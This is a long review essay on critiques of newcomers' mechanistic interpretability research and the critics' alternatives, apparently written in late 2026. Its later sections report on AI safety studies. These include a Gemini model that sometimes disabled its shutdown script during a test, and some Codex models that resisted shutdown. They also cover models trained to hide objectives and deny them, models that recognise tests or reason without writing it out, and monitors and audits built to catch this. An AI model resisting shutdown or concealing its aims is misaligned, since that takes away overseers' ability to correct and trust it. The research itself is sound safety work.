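Good work has also become harder to notice. In *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026) report that the workshop they chaired received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, while the share with a single author rose from 9% to 24%. The chairs sometimes read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed. Heavily AI-written papers received an average score of 3.82 from reviews that a detector classified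 as AI-written, compared with 3.08 from human-written reviews. The reviewing process could still pick out good papers, and more than 90% of spotlight papers contained little AI-written text. But most of the increase in submissions came after the period in which newcomers made their best-known discoveries. During that period, the field was small enough for people to read much of what appeared.

People can also mistake a weak result for a major success. A very large line of research grew out of sparse autoencoders before anyone showed that simple probes often beat them. An influential result may do little for safety, and the researchers it attracts then have less time for other work.

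Most failed projects do little direct damage because hardly anyone reads them, and the misleading results that do harm are usually the ones that get attention. Segerie's review of his own post quotes Casper's complaint that work on sparse autoencoders led to a viral claim that interpretability would be solved. Casper also thought it had prompted at least one policy memo calling safety advocates silly because the problem had already been solved. That publicity came from a laboratory's success, so it isn't evidence against beginners' projects, but it shows that exaggerated results can mislead people outside the field.

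Coefficient Giving is now somewhat more cautious about failure. It says that its estimates are more often optimistic than pessimistic and that failed bets can do real harm, which can be a practical reason to choose a safer project even when a riskier one has a higher estimated value. The formula's p and V call for the same caution, because the people who guess them often want to do the research.

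The cost k also depends on what newcomers would have done instead. In an optional survey of the summer 2023 MATS scholars, nine of the 17 who answered thought they would have spent the summer "somewhat less usefully" without the programme, and eight "much less usefully". The survey didn't compare interpretability with other safety research that the same people could have done with the same mentors.

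### Counting the failures

People who defend the newcomers' work usually point to the same few successes. This is survivorship bias, and it makes any risky activity look better than it is. Karnofsky acknowledged the problem in a footnote, but answered that the philanthropists he cited were prominent enough to have been on a short list before their famous grants, so he had not picked them from a huge number of candidates. Defenders of the newcomers can't give the same answer, because there were hundreds of newcomers and most were unknown. To avoid the bias, the defenders need to count all the attempts.

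Academic databases are little help in counting projects by newcomers and independent researchers. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* found only 3, 9 and 23 publications for the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2022, 2023 and 2024, yet one workshop received 143 submissions in 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on the topic at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as the year before, which implies about 27 in 2024. These counts combine work from laboratories, universities and outsiders, and leave out most forum posts and hackathon entries.

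MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* is the closest thing to a full list for one group of newcomers. It sorts former fellows by their last cohort. In the cohorts from winter 2023–24 to the end of the summer 2024 programme and its extension, 90 of 126 fellows had at least one publication. The median fellow had one paper in three of the four groups and three in the other, and fellows in each group averaged between 33 and 46 citations. The list covers every topic in AI safety. Most fellows finished something, but the figures don't show how many produced a hit.

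The programme's results were uneven. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, 446 fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers with more than 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37, meaning that 37 papers have at least 37 citations each and no other paper has more than 37. If there were exactly 150 papers, the other 113 could have at most 4,181 citations in total, so the top 37, about a quarter of the papers, must have at least 43% of the citations. Their real share is probably much higher, since the others are unlikely to all have 37 citations.

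Computer science in general has a similar pattern. *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025) analysed papers from ten leading conferences four years after publication. At each conference, the ten most cited papers were about a fifth of those analysed and received 40–50% of the citations. The other papers still received at least half, so citations don't support the extreme view that one success makes up for a hundred worthless projects. However, those conferences had already rejected the weakest submissions, and practical value may be more concentrated than citations.

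Even a perfect count of attempts would leave a lot of uncertainty, because hits are so rare. If there were exactly two hits among 200 projects, the 95% confidence interval for the true chance of a hit would run from about 0.1% to 3.6%. That range includes both the 1% and the 0.2% in the example, which imply very different verdicts. The size of a hit is just as uncertain. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007), on the economic returns to research, describes a few unpredictable innovations that may provide a large part of all the wealth created, and warns that judging research over a period with only a few major discoveries is unreliable at best and misleading at worst. This applies to sceptics too, since a few years without a major success would not prove that the bets were bad.

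### Do weak projects train strong researchers?

Another defence of weak projects is that newcomers may learn to do research on them and do something valuable later, even if none of the projects succeeds. MATS staff said they expected more impact from scholars' careers than from what scholars produced during the programme. Some mentors told their scholars not to worry about output and to change projects often, to develop better judgement.

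Research on scientific careers lends this some support. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) tested the "random impact rule", under which a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of papers she writes. The rule held in every group except academics followed around the time they received tenure. Under this rule, if a newcomer writes 20 papers, there is a 10% chance that her most cited paper is one of the first two. Her early projects are therefore a poor guide to what she will contribute if she stays in research.

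Many alumni stayed in the field. In the alumni survey of early to mid 2024, 78% of the 72 respondents were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% independently. Sixty-eight percent had published alignment research, most often as a LessWrong post. But only 46% of alumni answered, and if everyone who didn't answer had left the field, the share working on alignment would be about 36%. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 scholars who continued their projects after the main programme. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, and three-quarters had published results in some form.

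These figures don't measure the effect of the training, because MATS chose people who already had promise, and many would have found another way into the field. Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative. In a 2025 survey by MATS, 32 alumni credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger résumé may only change which of two equally good people gets a job.

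The surveys also don't show that weak projects are good training by themselves. In the 2024 survey, 72% of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. Someone who works alone through a list of open problems gets much less of either. One participant in the dialogue with Nanda suggested that interpretability might be good practice for related work that did more for safety, even if it did little itself. That may be true, but other subjects with quick feedback could provide the same practice.

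Critics reply that a popular entry route also discourages people. About 2,200 people applied for about 120 places in MATS in summer 2026, so most got only a rejection. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes its writer spending about seven months of 2025 concentrating on job and fellowship applications, and concludes that entry-level positions had become practically impossible for entry-level people to get. One reader complained in reply that introductory groups attract people by telling them how few others work on the problem, and that these recruits then face repeated rejection. Another thought the real shortage was of money, because there weren't many senior jobs for better-trained people either.

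*How to Properly Reject AI Safety Fellowship Applicants* argues that rejections can push motivated people out of the field, partly because applicants who nearly got in receive the same letter as everyone else who was rejected. Even a MATS alumnus said the programme had left them feeling they had no place in AI safety and had slowed their involvement. A 2026 post, *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, describes a fair amount of burnout among people already working in the field.

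These are mostly personal accounts from after 2024, and they concern AI safety in general rather than interpretability. They don't show how many people gave up or what those people would have achieved. But they suggest a loss that alumni surveys can't measure, because the surveys cover only people who got a place. If one in twenty of the applicants MATS turned away in 2026 was capable and left for good, the field lost about 100 people, nearly as many as the programme admitted. Some of them, though, would never have considered AI safety if programmes like MATS had not existed.

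## Which projects did critics want instead?

Critics disagreed about what newcomers should have done instead. Some wanted researchers to show that interpretability was useful for practical tasks, and some wanted to study networks at a higher level than neurons and circuits. Others wanted most newcomers to leave interpretability, or wanted to recruit different people.

### Testing interpretability on practical tasks

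Casper proposed his own research programme in February 2023, near the end of the same series as his complaints. He wanted a toolbox of efficient, automatic methods, and thought good benchmarks might be among the field's most important and neglected needs. He thought a useful tool should let someone predict how a network will handle unusual inputs, control the network by editing its weights, or replace it with a simpler program. His two puzzles with hidden rules tested whether people could find such a program.

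He tested prediction with trojans, which are faults that researchers plant in a network. Suppose a researcher trains an image classifier to call any photograph a fish if it contains a certain sticker. The classifier works normally on other photographs, so testing it on those won't reveal the fault. She then gives the classifier to people who have an interpretability tool but know nothing about the sticker, and counts how often they identify the fault. She can check their answers because she planted the fault herself, whereas nobody has a known correct answer for what a neuron in an ordinary network means.

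Casper and his colleagues had just built a benchmark like this for image networks, which he discussed with Filan (2023). People did better with several tools at once than with any single tool. But testing with people took a lot of time and money, and CLIP, a model that matches images to text, did poorly when the team used it instead of people.

Casper suggested that newer researchers study how existing tools work in combination, which he called low-hanging fruit. He cited a 2017 paper that greatly improved a method of training AI systems by trial and error just by combining published tricks. He also wanted people to look for faults in widely used systems. Finding a confirmed fault in a real product is good evidence that a tool works, and he hoped such discoveries would lead governments to require audits, much as US regulators require clinical trials for new drugs.

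Besides automating the search for hypotheses, Casper proposed latent adversarial training to deal with deception. In ordinary adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. That fails if nobody can produce the input that sets off the bad behaviour. For example, a model might misbehave only when its input contains the factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise. The latent version disturbs the model's activations instead of its input, which might set off the behaviour without that input.

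Casper suggested a small experiment to test this. The researcher picks ordinary English phrases that never occur in a language model's training text but that the model has learned enough English to produce, then trains it never to say them, even while she disturbs its activations. Casper considered this the same technical problem as removing deception, because in both cases the training data encourages a behaviour without containing examples of it.

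Greenblatt and Shlegeris also wanted practical tests. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Shlegeris said that Nanda's MATS scholars should either do something useful with a model's internals or test the ambitious hope of explaining whole models, and should not extend mediocre explanations to bigger models.

Nanda already had some useful questions in mind, such as why a model refuses a request, why a jailbreak works and why models make things up. One of the Redwood researchers said he would be shocked and very impressed if any of these projects succeeded, because by his standard no interpretability project had ever succeeded on a model trained for a real task. He suggested that a good explanation of refusal should let researchers write requests that look innocent but that the model firmly refuses. He also suggested checking whether they could have learned the same thing by experimenting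 with prompts or training a probe.

The direct test of the ambitious hope is much harder. In a comment under *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Greenblatt wrote that researchers should be able to explain almost any randomly chosen part of a model so well that an AI built from the explanations performs as well as one trained with 90% of the original computing power. He thought the full explanation could be at most 1,000 times shorter than the model. For a trillion-parameter model, even counting only one bit per parameter, the explanation would be at least a billion bits long. At ten bits per word, that is 100 million words, or about 200,000 pages.

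Greenblatt proposed smaller versions of the test. He said he would be very impressed if someone could explain arbitrary parts of GPT-2 medium well enough to match the performance of GPT-2 small. He also suggested using tasks on which a newer model is much better than an older one. In his example, GPT-4 solves 50% of a set of interview-level programming problems and GPT-3.5 solves 20%. An explanation of GPT-4 that solved 40% would recover (40 − 20) / (50 − 20), or two-thirds, of the difference, so it would have to include something GPT-3.5 lacks. Shlegeris expected Nanda's scholars to fail at this kind of project but wanted them to try, since one of Nanda's main hopes for the field depended on it.

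### Studying representations instead of parts

In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the field had picked the wrong level of description. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, and had co-written the 2023 paper on controlling models through their representations. They compared neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They doubted that anyone could reduce the behaviour of a leading model, whose weights fill terabytes, to a paragraph. They also argued that a short explanation has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

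That is a good argument against short explanations, but it does not rule out Greenblatt's 200,000 pages, which nobody would try to hold in mind and software could search. Hendrycks and Hiscott also pointed out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. They took this as a sign that how the parts are organised matters more than any individual part.

The critics proposed representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them. They wrote that it had made models more honest, more resistant to attack and able to unlearn dangerous knowledge, but gave no figures. Much of representation engineering is close to the steering vectors that newcomers were already making in 2023. A newcomer who followed the critics' advice would therefore have moved from circuits to steering while still working on interpretability,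 broadly defined.

One reader replied that the two approaches overlap. His team had fine-tuned a small Llama model on the writings of Marcus Aurelius and looked for the features this added. When the team removed 15 features one at a time, 13 of the removals hardly changed the model's predictions. The team then grouped features that were often active together, and three of the five groups had between two and seven times the effect of the best single feature. The team used tools from the bottom-up approach, but the useful unit was a larger pattern, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect.

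Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted funders to spend less on mechanistic work and safety planners to assume that it would fail, but they did not want all of it to stop.

### Leaving interpretability

Segerie argued for other work mainly because many dangers would remain even if interpretability succeeded completely, just as nuclear weapons are still dangerous although people understand how they work. By his estimate, at least half the items on one published list of AI risks did not directly involve deception, the problem interpretability researchers most hoped to detect. He believed that enough coordination between companies and governments could prevent a disaster, but that interpretability alone could not. He wanted people to slow AI development by building a safety culture, wait a couple of decades and then reconsider.

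*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* suggests several kinds of work:

- Technical work for governance would include standards for auditing, licensing and monitoring AI developers, and definitions clear enough for policymakers to use.
- Benchmarks would measure dangerous capabilities, and public demonstrations would show what existing models could already do. Segerie thought the demonstrations mostly needed good stories and video editing, and warned against making models more dangerous to produce them.
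- Work on robustness would look for attacks that get past a model's safeguards. He admired a 2023 paper that did this to leading models without explaining anything inside them, and thought the safety community would have gone wild if interpretability had produced the same result.
- Outreach would include courses, newsletters and videos. He thought two YouTube channels had plausibly reduced risk more than all interpretability research combined.

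Segerie also wanted people to monitor models' written reasoning. He thought the first AI systems with roughly human ability would have to write out part of any plan for a catastrophe, where an overseer could read it, because they could not work out the whole plan in a single pass through the network. This approach requires models to reason in language people understand and to write what reflects how they reached their answer. Segerie gave this scenario a probability of about 60%, while Fabien Roger, who had proposed the underlying hypotheses, gave it 20%.

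Newcomers could have tested those conditions by checking whether models hide messages in ordinary text or leave out the real reasons for an answer. Segerie also wanted developers to make the conditions more likely to hold, for instance by avoiding training on AI-generated text and training models to reason step by step.

He still thought interpretability was useful for recruitment. He taught it in his courses because students found it so engaging, but he thought most people it attracted should then work on something else unless they were unusually suited to it.

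### Recruiting different people

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth wanted the work done by people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. The doctorate itself did not matter to him, since he has only an undergraduate degree. But he thought a doctorate in most other technical fields, including machine learning, did not give people comparable general skills. He had tried training people without this background and concluded that nothing could replace years of technical study.

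He gave no list of projects because he expected suitable people to find their own approaches to the hard problems. He also wanted them to form a community largely separate from the existing field, with its own venues, so that their colleagues would reward progress on those problems.

Wentworth's proposal differed less from existing recruitment than his essay suggests. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, has a doctorate in physics, and he says the programme's ideal applicant already has technical research experience, preferably at postgraduate level, in a field such as physics, mathematics or machine learning. One reviewer of the essay summed up its remedy as "recruit smarter people to the field" and found it neither interesting nor insightful. The criticism is a bit unfair, because Wentworth also made a specific claim about which background helps, but he supported it mainly with his impressions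 of people he had met.

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who could do the work | How to measure progress | Main risk addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper: benchmarks, planted faults, automated hypotheses | Beginners could combine tools, but automation needs experienced researchers | Faults found, compared with other tools | Hidden faults, including deception |
| Greenblatt and Shlegeris: useful tasks or a direct test | Trainees with good mentors | Results against simpler methods, or share of a model's ability explained | Deception, and AI actions that people can't follow |
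| Hendrycks and Hiscott: representations | Anyone who can run an open model | Changes in a model's behaviour | Dishonesty, misuse and attacks on safeguards |
| Segerie: governance, evaluations, robustness, outreach, written reasoning | Writers and organisers as well as programmers | Test scores for some of the work, nothing clear for outreach or governance | Misuse, accidents and competition between developers, as well as deception |
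| Wentworth: hard conceptual problems | People with years of technical study | Expert judgement of whether somebody has a way in | Losing control of AI smarter than people |

The critics disagreed most sharply over measurement. Casper, Greenblatt and Shlegeris wanted projects with results that anyone could check, because they thought the field had accepted results too easily. Wentworth thought the preference for visible results drove people towards easy problems. A grant-maker could fund both kinds of project, but it could not judge them by the same standard after six months.

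Wentworth and Segerie would also have given different advice to Alice, the newcomer in Wentworth's story who gives up a hard alignment problem for governance. Wentworth sees the field losing someone who understands its hardest problems, while Segerie would have been pleased with her choice, since governance was near the top of his list.

Others also objected to automating mechanistic explanation, as Casper wanted to do. Segerie feared that a system able to rewrite GPT-4 as readable code would already be smarter than humans and could help AI systems improve themselves. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubted that models follow processes people can understand at all, and if so, automation would mostly produce bad explanations faster.

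Casper and Redwood both supported testing interpretability tools on planted faults, up to a point. One of the Redwood researchers suggested training a model to write in a sad tone whenever a text contains incorrect code, then using interpretability to discover the condition. But the Redwood researchers doubted that planted deception would be a fair test of whether tools can detect deception that arises naturally. A team limited to simple training methods might plant deception that is much easier to find than the natural kind, while a team with no limits could design the model to defeat even tools that would have caught a natural case. This objection is weaker against Casper's benchmark as a way of comparing tools, because every tool faces the same faults.

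Casper and Segerie both liked latent adversarial training, and Greenblatt agreed with Segerie that a model's written reasoning could already rule out a good deal of dangerous planning without much understanding of its internals.

### How well did the critics argue for their alternatives?

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie wrote that he would not argue much for his technical alternatives. Richard Ngo objected in the comments that the post listed other research directions without showing that they were valuable. He also considered most research on coordination shallow, because it helps people act now but does not teach them how to do better in the long term. Segerie conceded that he had not made the positive case for governance and hoped to do so in another post, though he thought his sections on preventing deception were productive. Ngo told another critic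 that people worked on interpretability mainly because they saw no alternative as promising, so a careful case for something else would be the best way to change their minds.

The same objection applies to Hendrycks and Hiscott, who described a decade of disappointing interpretability results in detail but supported their own approach with a short list of successes, several from Hendrycks's own group. It applies less to Casper and the Redwood researchers, because many of their projects came with a test that the project could fail.

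Several critics therefore compared what interpretability had achieved with what they hoped their alternatives would achieve. Casper had warned against judging different kinds of solution by different standards, which applies here too. A fair comparison in 2023 would have covered the results of a typical beginner's governance paper or robustness project, not only those of the best ones.

### Could newcomers have done this work?

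Beginners would have had enough computing power for most of the work critics wanted. They could plant a fault in a small model, combine published tools or make a steering vector on the same cheap hardware that people used to study circuits. Governance research and outreach needed hardly any computing power. Segerie quoted Ngo's own career advice, in which Ngo called it very plausible that someone with no background could, within six months, write a post or paper advancing knowledge of a governance topic. Six months is longer than a ten-week programme, and Ngo's figure was an estimate rather than a record of what beginners had done.

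The refusal project shows that trainees could work on a real task. A week after the dialogue between Nanda and the Redwood researchers, Andy Arditi posted early experiments on refusal in the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which led to the discovery of the refusal direction. Nanda had already been planning such projects, so the dialogue probably did not prompt this one. Arditi had Nanda as a mentor, though, and few beginners had a mentor like him.

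Other projects were out of reach. Outsiders could not examine GPT-4's weights, although they could have attempted the GPT-2 version of Greenblatt's test. Wentworth's plan deliberately excluded most newcomers. Automating hypotheses was a hard research problem in 2023, and a beginner with ten weeks was unlikely to get far. It became more accessible once AI systems could do part of the work. In November 2025, Chenhao Tan argued in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that models such as Claude and Gemini could already conduct interpretability research when told to, and that the bottleneck was now reviewing and trusting their output.

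A lack of mentors and teaching material was probably a bigger obstacle than a lack of computing power. Segerie observed that MATS's interpretability places were among the most competitive, and that people who tried hard for them and failed lost motivation. Some of those applicants could have worked on evaluations or robustness without taking anyone away from interpretability. But they would have needed mentors in those subjects, and something like Nanda's list of 200 problems and his software to get started. None of the critics' proposals came with comparable material for beginners, though Casper's two puzzles were a small step towards it.

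## Have the critics' alternatives done better for safety?

On 1 December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had given up its main goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It now worked on whatever seemed most likely to help powerful AI go well. Four of the eight people who signed the post, Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy, Bilal Chughtai and Callum McDougall, were known for work on circuits, toy models or single attention heads.

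### Pragmatic interpretability

A project now starts from a goal that would matter for safety, which the team calls a North Star. The goal usually concerns future AI systems that nobody can study yet, so the researchers choose a measurable substitute on today's models, called a proxy task. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering the model or training a probe, and develop something new only when these fail. Researchers who prefer to explore first get about two weeks before they have to look for a proxy task.

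Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang followed this pattern in a MATS project that the team supervised. Training data sometimes contains a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove. For example, a capable model may notice hints that it is in training and learn to behave well only when it sees them. The North Star was to control what a model learns from such data. For the proxy task, every training example contained a misleading cue, and the two had to stop the model learning it without changing the data. Several ideas failed. Then they tried removing the directions that represented the unwanted concept from the model's activations during training. For a single direction d of length one, each activation a becomes

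a′ = a − (a · d)d

so an activation of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4) when d is (1, 0). The model can't use the concept to fit its training examples and has to learn something else. Casademunt and Juang used the method, among other things, against emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave more generally.

In another case, the simplest method was enough to explain a worrying behaviour. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems in a computer terminal and told it that it would shut down partway through. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to let the shutdown happen. Examining the internals of such a large model takes substantial resources, so the team read its written reasoning instead, which suggested that it was trying to follow two conflicting instructions. When the team added that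 shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, which confirmed the explanation. The explanation may not cover other models, because the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

The team was most critical of its own work on sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 making the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, without knowing what any given level of accuracy was useful for. Nanda and his colleagues thought they had learned little about the method's promise in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper, and far more from practical tests such as the comparison with linear probes.

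Nanda and his colleagues were conceding a good deal to the critics of 2023, and they thanked Casper, Shlegeris and Greenblatt, among others, for making these points first. They no longer thought that looking inside a model was inherently more rigorous than testing its behaviour. They left toy models and GPT-2 small off their list of good places to explore, because it is too easy to end up studying quirks of those models that don't generalise. But unlike Segerie, they did not tell people to leave the field. They thought interpretability researchers' skills carried over to safety problems, and they still wanted some people to pursue complete reverse engineering as "one bet among several".

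### The auditing game

In early 2025 Anthropic ran a test similar to Casper's planted faults, using a language model. Its researchers trained the model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to deny doing so. They invented the biases, so nobody could spot the problem just by reading the answers. Four teams then tried to discover the hidden objective.

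Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only query the model as an ordinary customer would, failed, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly review of papers. The researchers then compared eight techniques, this time knowing the answer. Searching the training data and inspecting sparse autoencoder features worked best, although keyword searches helped only people who already knew what to look for. One promising technique, which needed no access to the model's internals, was to make the model write as another character, such as the user, who shared its knowledge but had no reason to keep the secret.

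This is one of the better results for sparse autoencoders on a safety problem, but the game was easier than a real audit would be. The researchers had planted the objective partly by training the model on documents about it, and the teams' dataset included some of these documents. Nanda and his colleagues therefore thought some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search", and doubted they would work on a model that had developed bad aims on its own. They still considered the game great work.

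In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a copy of the auditing game model that anyone could study, built on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). The copy also resists ordinary questioning. *Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes training an honest second persona that an auditor can switch on. It uses this copy as its main test and reports a 0% success rate for standard techniques.

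### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Testing tools on one hidden objective can't show which work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which displayed it, and others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, and the one that also penalised confessions directly worked better. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

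The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the audited model and use one extra tool, and then it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. The team ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool, or 896 for each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
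| Writing the user's next message, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose first words the agent supplies, with the helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work entirely from outside the model. The five tools that use its internals helped only on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and with the weaker method of preventing confessions, but made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. Tools that helped on easy models often hurt on harder ones. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

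So on this test the critics were right that prompting, used well, beats the field's own tools. But the scores depend on the agent as well as the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence that the agent did not use, could not separate from noise or failed to turn into a hypothesis. A human expert might do more with the same evidence, as some did in the auditing game. The results also support the Redwood researchers' warning about planted faults, because how the team planted a behaviour strongly affected how easy it was to find. With its best tool, the agent succeeded on more than 80% of the models trained on documents, and it gained much less on the others.

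Internal methods have since done better. In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described a tool that turns an activation into readable text. One copy of the language model learns to describe the activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training makes the difference between the original a and the rebuilt â as small as possible:

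activation a → description → rebuilt activation â

A sparse autoencoder has to express an activation as a few entries from a list, whereas this method can describe it in any words. Agents with this tool did better than the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data, which removes the main weakness of the auditing game. During a check of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions also revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their case studies with other methods.

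### Probes as monitors

Probes are the simplest internal method that companies can use while a model is running. A linear probe needs one multiplication for each number in an activation, or about 4,000 per token for an activation of 4,000 numbers. A separate monitoring model with a billion parameters would need roughly a billion multiplications per token.

A probe that scores well on tests can still raise mostly false alarms in monitoring, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a million requests are harmful, and that a probe catches 95 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It raises about 10,100 alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred is real, so an alarm alone would be useless as a reason to block someone. A probe that takes little compute is therefore most useful as a first filter, with a larger model reading only the flagged requests, about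 1% of the total.

The best evidence for probes is still the DeepMind comparison, in which a linear probe detected unfamiliar harmful requests almost perfectly. Nanda and his colleagues say interpretability researchers can offer such low-compute monitors, among other things. Shallow Review's *Monitoring concepts*, a guide to recent safety research, lists work on reusing a model's own activations so that safety classifiers need less compute. The first person named on that work is Hoagy Cunningham, who led the outsiders' 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders.

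Probes for deception are further from practical use, because training one requires reliable examples of a model deceiving someone. Nanda and his colleagues thought it would be reasonable to postpone work on lie detection until researchers found better natural examples.

### Written reasoning and tests of behaviour

Reading models' written reasoning, the alternative Segerie favored, worked well at first, as in the shutdown case, but it may be becoming less useful. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cited OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models may still need written reasoning for the long plans that worried Segerie, but they can do more and more without it. Lindsey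 thinks this makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly, and it is now one of the better arguments for interpretability.

Tests of behaviour have become a routine part of AI companies' safety work, as Segerie wanted. Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide when their safety plans require stronger protection, although a model that hides its abilities could defeat them. Automated audits have also made progress:

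- In 2025 an Anthropic agent that held hundreds of probing conversations at once found seven of ten behaviours planted in test models, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. A second agent designed tests of its own, and 88% of them measured what they should.
- In January 2026 Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had a person and an auditing agent examine five models. The pair identified all three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones.

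Neither result covers a model that is good at hiding. Tests are also often easy to recognise. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) used a "realism win rate" to measure how hard it was to tell audit transcripts from real use. The rate averaged 4.6% for audits that looked for cheating on coding tasks, and rose to 32.8% when the auditor had real system prompts, tools and code. The models cheated about as often in either case, so the artificial setting doesn't seem to have distorted this result. The artificial setting mattered much more with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved only after researchers had suppressed its suspicion of being tested. The critics' favourite kind of evidence therefore depended on a very simple interpretability method. Nanda and his colleagues point out that the best vector came from a single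 pair of contrasting prompts.

### Objections to the pragmatic approach

A method can score well on a proxy task without achieving the goal behind it. Nanda and his colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so could score perfectly on a test but miss every strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy might diverge from the goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of their post, objects that they never explain how anyone would notice such a divergence, or who should check for it and when. The objection is fair, especially for a beginner with ten weeks to improve a score.

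Lindsey's work on Sonnet 4.5 raises a more specific problem with using measurable tasks to guide research. He began by wondering what would happen if he steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. If his team had tried to raise the misbehaviour rate, it could have succeeded by finding a vector that made the model worse. Trying to lower the rate would have been no better. Suppressing the model's remarks about being tested was a safer target, but many vectors did that without changing how the model behaved. Lindsey therefore uses measurable tasks to check a finding at the end, not to guide the research. Nanda and his colleagues describe his five-person team as unusually successful at exploring, but think it can work this way because it has excellent judgement and early access to new models, which few newcomers have.

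In a comment on the DeepMind post, Richard Ngo renewed his objection to planning backwards from impact, this time citing Newton and Darwin. Nanda and his colleagues accepted that undirected research might produce the greatest breakthroughs, and said members of their own team disagreed about how much of it to do. But they argued that many researchers already prefer undirected work, so an extra person should probably move toward directed research.

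The best outside discoveries fit both positions. Turner's group did not start the maze project with a proxy task, and one would have been hard to justify in advance. But they could see at once that the network ignored the cheese, so the idea would have passed a two-week check. Sparse autoencoders also passed their first test, on artificial data. If they had been required to show practical results in 2023, they might have failed, and researchers would have lost a tool that proved useful for discovery.

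Practical safety work may also speed up AI development. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that turned language models into usable chatbots, and people still argue about whether it did more for safety or for the industry. Audits may do the same. Anthropic uses its current models to help develop the next ones, and an audit that finds no sign of sabotage makes it easier to continue. Nanda and his colleagues deny that they changed course to prove themselves useful to Google, but their work could speed up development whatever their motives.

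This argument favours work that is useful for safety but of little use for products, such as finding ways to tell when a model is hiding an ability. It doesn't clearly favour ambitious interpretability, because a full understanding of how models work would also help people build better ones.

### Does anyone still want to explain the whole network?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay that working out what models are thinking seemed "a task of overriding importance". His company's interpretability team has since moved closer to DeepMind's position. Lindsey wrote that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but that over the past year it had turned to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on catching misaligned behaviour that a model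 doesn't put into words, and on tracing the causes of incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets. It also studies how models think at several levels of description, which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended.

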